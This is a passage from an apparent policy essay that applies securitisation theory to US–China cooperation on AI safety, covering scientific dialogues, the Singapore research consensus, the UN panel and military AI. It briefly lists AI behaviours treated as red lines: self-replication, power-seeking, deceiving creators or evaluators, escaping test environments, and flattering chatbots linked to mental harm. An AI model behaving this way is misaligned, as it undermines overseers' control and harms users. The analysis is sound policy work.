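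The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 shows how this could work. Thirty-five states accepted Europe's existing borders, as Moscow wanted, and promised to respect human rights and allow more contact between people. Activists in Moscow and Prague then pressed their governments to keep these promises. The governments jailed many of them, which was one limit of détente.

Détente also involved a moral compromise. In the late 1980s Wæver thought the East–West conflict could be managed but not solved in the foreseeable future, and that Western governments should not directly support opposition movements in the East. He recognised that critics could accuse him of protecting those in power. Détente was also fragile. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, President Jimmy Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote on a new arms treaty, and the United States boycotted the Moscow Olympics.

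The American–Chinese talks of 2026 look most like stabilisation, though this is an inference. The rivalry continues, but the two governments discuss AI alongside tariffs, and the Treasury leads for the United States. Wæver thought change was possible only if each side felt the other recognised its position, and Beijing is unlikely to feel this while Washington limits its access to chips. The moral problem could also return. Chan (2026) writes in *China is scared of AI* that Chinese officials do not want chatbots to say the "wrong" things about Tiananmen Square. An American government that valued calm talks might stop objecting to such censorship.

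In **replacement**, one threat leaves security politics and another takes its place. Hansen cites research on Turkey, whose governments stopped treating Syria and Iran as threats and began treating northern Iraq as one. The theorist Andreas Behnke, following Schmitt, thinks replacement is inevitable because communities need enemies. If he is right, Washington and Beijing might cooperate best by treating runaway AI as their common enemy. Wæver's example of a benign replacement is Europe after 1945, which treated its own violent past as the danger to avoid.

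Chinese leaders may not be ready for that exchange. Chan reports that Chinese companies and policymakers think AI that rapidly improves itself is a long way off, and worry more about social and political unrest. However, according to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Xi's July 2026 speech in Shanghai contains his first known mention of losing control of AI, though it is unclear whether he meant what Western safety researchers mean by it.

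**Rearticulation** goes furthest, because it resolves the dispute behind the security claim. Denmark and Germany fought over their border region in the nineteenth century, then held a referendum there in 1920 and later agreed on how to treat the minorities on each side. The border is now barely a political issue. No similar settlement is in sight for chips or distillation. Smaller AI disputes might be resolved, for example by agreeing on a way to trace an agent to the company that runs it.

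The remaining form, **silencing**, removes a subject from security politics by ignoring the people in danger. After the civil war in Sierra Leone, aid programmes treated male fighters as a possible threat to peace and paid for their return to civilian life. They classed women who had fought as victims or camp followers, and many of these women did not get the same support. An incident channel could also overlook people in danger if governments counted only damage to their own systems. The first report of the UN's scientific panel on AI documents links between flattering chatbots and severe mental harm, but few people would think to raise that harm with Beijing.

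### What scientists, standards bodies and the UN have achieved

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) met in Oxford in 2023, in Beijing and Venice in 2024, and in Shanghai in July 2025, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. The red lines in the Beijing meeting's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) include AI systems that copy or improve themselves on their own, seek power or deceive their creators. In Venice the scientists turned to enforcement. Under their *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, developers would have to show their own governments that a system would not cross the lines, and countries could make market access depend on compliance.

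These scientists describe AI as a possible catastrophe for everyone and the other country's researchers as partners, which makes their approach a form of replacement. They do not want to take AI out of security politics altogether.

No government is known to have made the red lines binding. The closest is the third version of China's safety framework, which lists self-improvement, deception of evaluators and escape from test environments as dangers. But the framework is only guidance, as the analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, and it gives independent evaluators no enforceable right to keep monitoring a model during training. The Chinese committee may have taken its list from the scientists or drawn it from the same research.

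Singapore's government has tried a more modest approach. In April 2025 it brought researchers together to agree on what most needed studying, and they published *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a successor whose writing was led by Casper and Mindermann (2026), had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and Huawei. It adds preparation for failures and misuse to the earlier themes of assessing, building and controlling AI systems, because prevention alone has proved insufficient.

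The 2026 text presents safety research as a mutual interest, even among competitors. It cites Bucknall and colleagues for this, but Bucknall is also a contributor to the text, so the two sources are not independent. The approach is close to stabilisation, because researchers can follow it while their governments remain rivals. It requires little of those governments. The text describes itself as "not a policy document", and its contributors include people from British, Japanese, Korean and Indian public bodies and a Chinese state research institute, but nobody from an American federal agency. Casper and Mindermann also write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. In those cases, a rule requiring companies to use those methods would have helped more than further research.

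Technical standards come closer to such rules. European standards bodies have approved a first standard to support the EU's AI Act. The act gives that standard a route into law, but the EU has postponed the act's rules for high-risk systems by 16 months. In July 2026 the same Chinese state institute invited organisations worldwide to pool their methods for testing models. Experts whom Tanner and colleagues consulted warned that the United States and China might adopt separate standards for AI agents.

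The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members. In its first report, in July 2026, the panel estimated that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent. It also warned that reliable methods of control were falling behind what AI agents can do. The co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, chose not to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the panel's evidence. The UN dialogue that received the report is mandated to meet only once more, in May 2027. In its consultations, governments put building their own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first.

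Desecuritisation is supposed to return a subject to political debate, but expert panels and standards committees can take it out of politics. Hansen allows that this may sometimes be a useful pause, when public attention would immediately push the subject back into security politics. That reasoning supports the UN panel's silence on policy, since a recommendation about chips would have divided its audience at once, but somebody still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

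The agreement among these forums is also narrower than it looks, because they share members. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel, helped steer the Singapore report and took part in the Venice dialogue. The Chinese scholars Andrew Yao and Xue Lan were involved in both the Singapore report and the Venice dialogue. The Venice statement called for incident reporting two years before Washington proposed its channel to Beijing. Nobody has shown that the scientists influenced Bessent, though they had at least made the idea familiar.

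### Whether military AI can leave security politics

Armed forces exist to deal with threats to survival, so military AI as a whole is unlikely to become ordinary policy while Washington and Beijing plan for a possible war. The difficulty of verification makes this even less likely. Katzke and Futerman draw on research by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who found that arms control works best when inspectors can easily tell military from civilian uses and when the technology is not integrated throughout the economy and the armed forces. General-purpose AI meets neither condition, because the same model could schedule deliveries or air raids. A single enormous project to build superintelligence would be easier to recognise, and no economy would depend on it yet.

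American policy has recently made military AI more of a security matter. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. George Chen of the advisory firm The Asia Group suggested in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (The Straits Times) that later meetings with China could cover sensitive subjects such as AI weapons, once the two sides trust each other more.

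Rival governments need not trust each other on everything before treating some AI safety cooperation as ordinary policy. In 1972, during détente, the American and Soviet navies agreed on rules to prevent dangerous encounters at sea. Their officers met regularly to review incidents, even though both navies still prepared to sink each other's ships. A comparable AI rule might specify how an unmanned vessel should signal that it has lost contact with its operators, without requiring either government to disclose the vessel's purpose.
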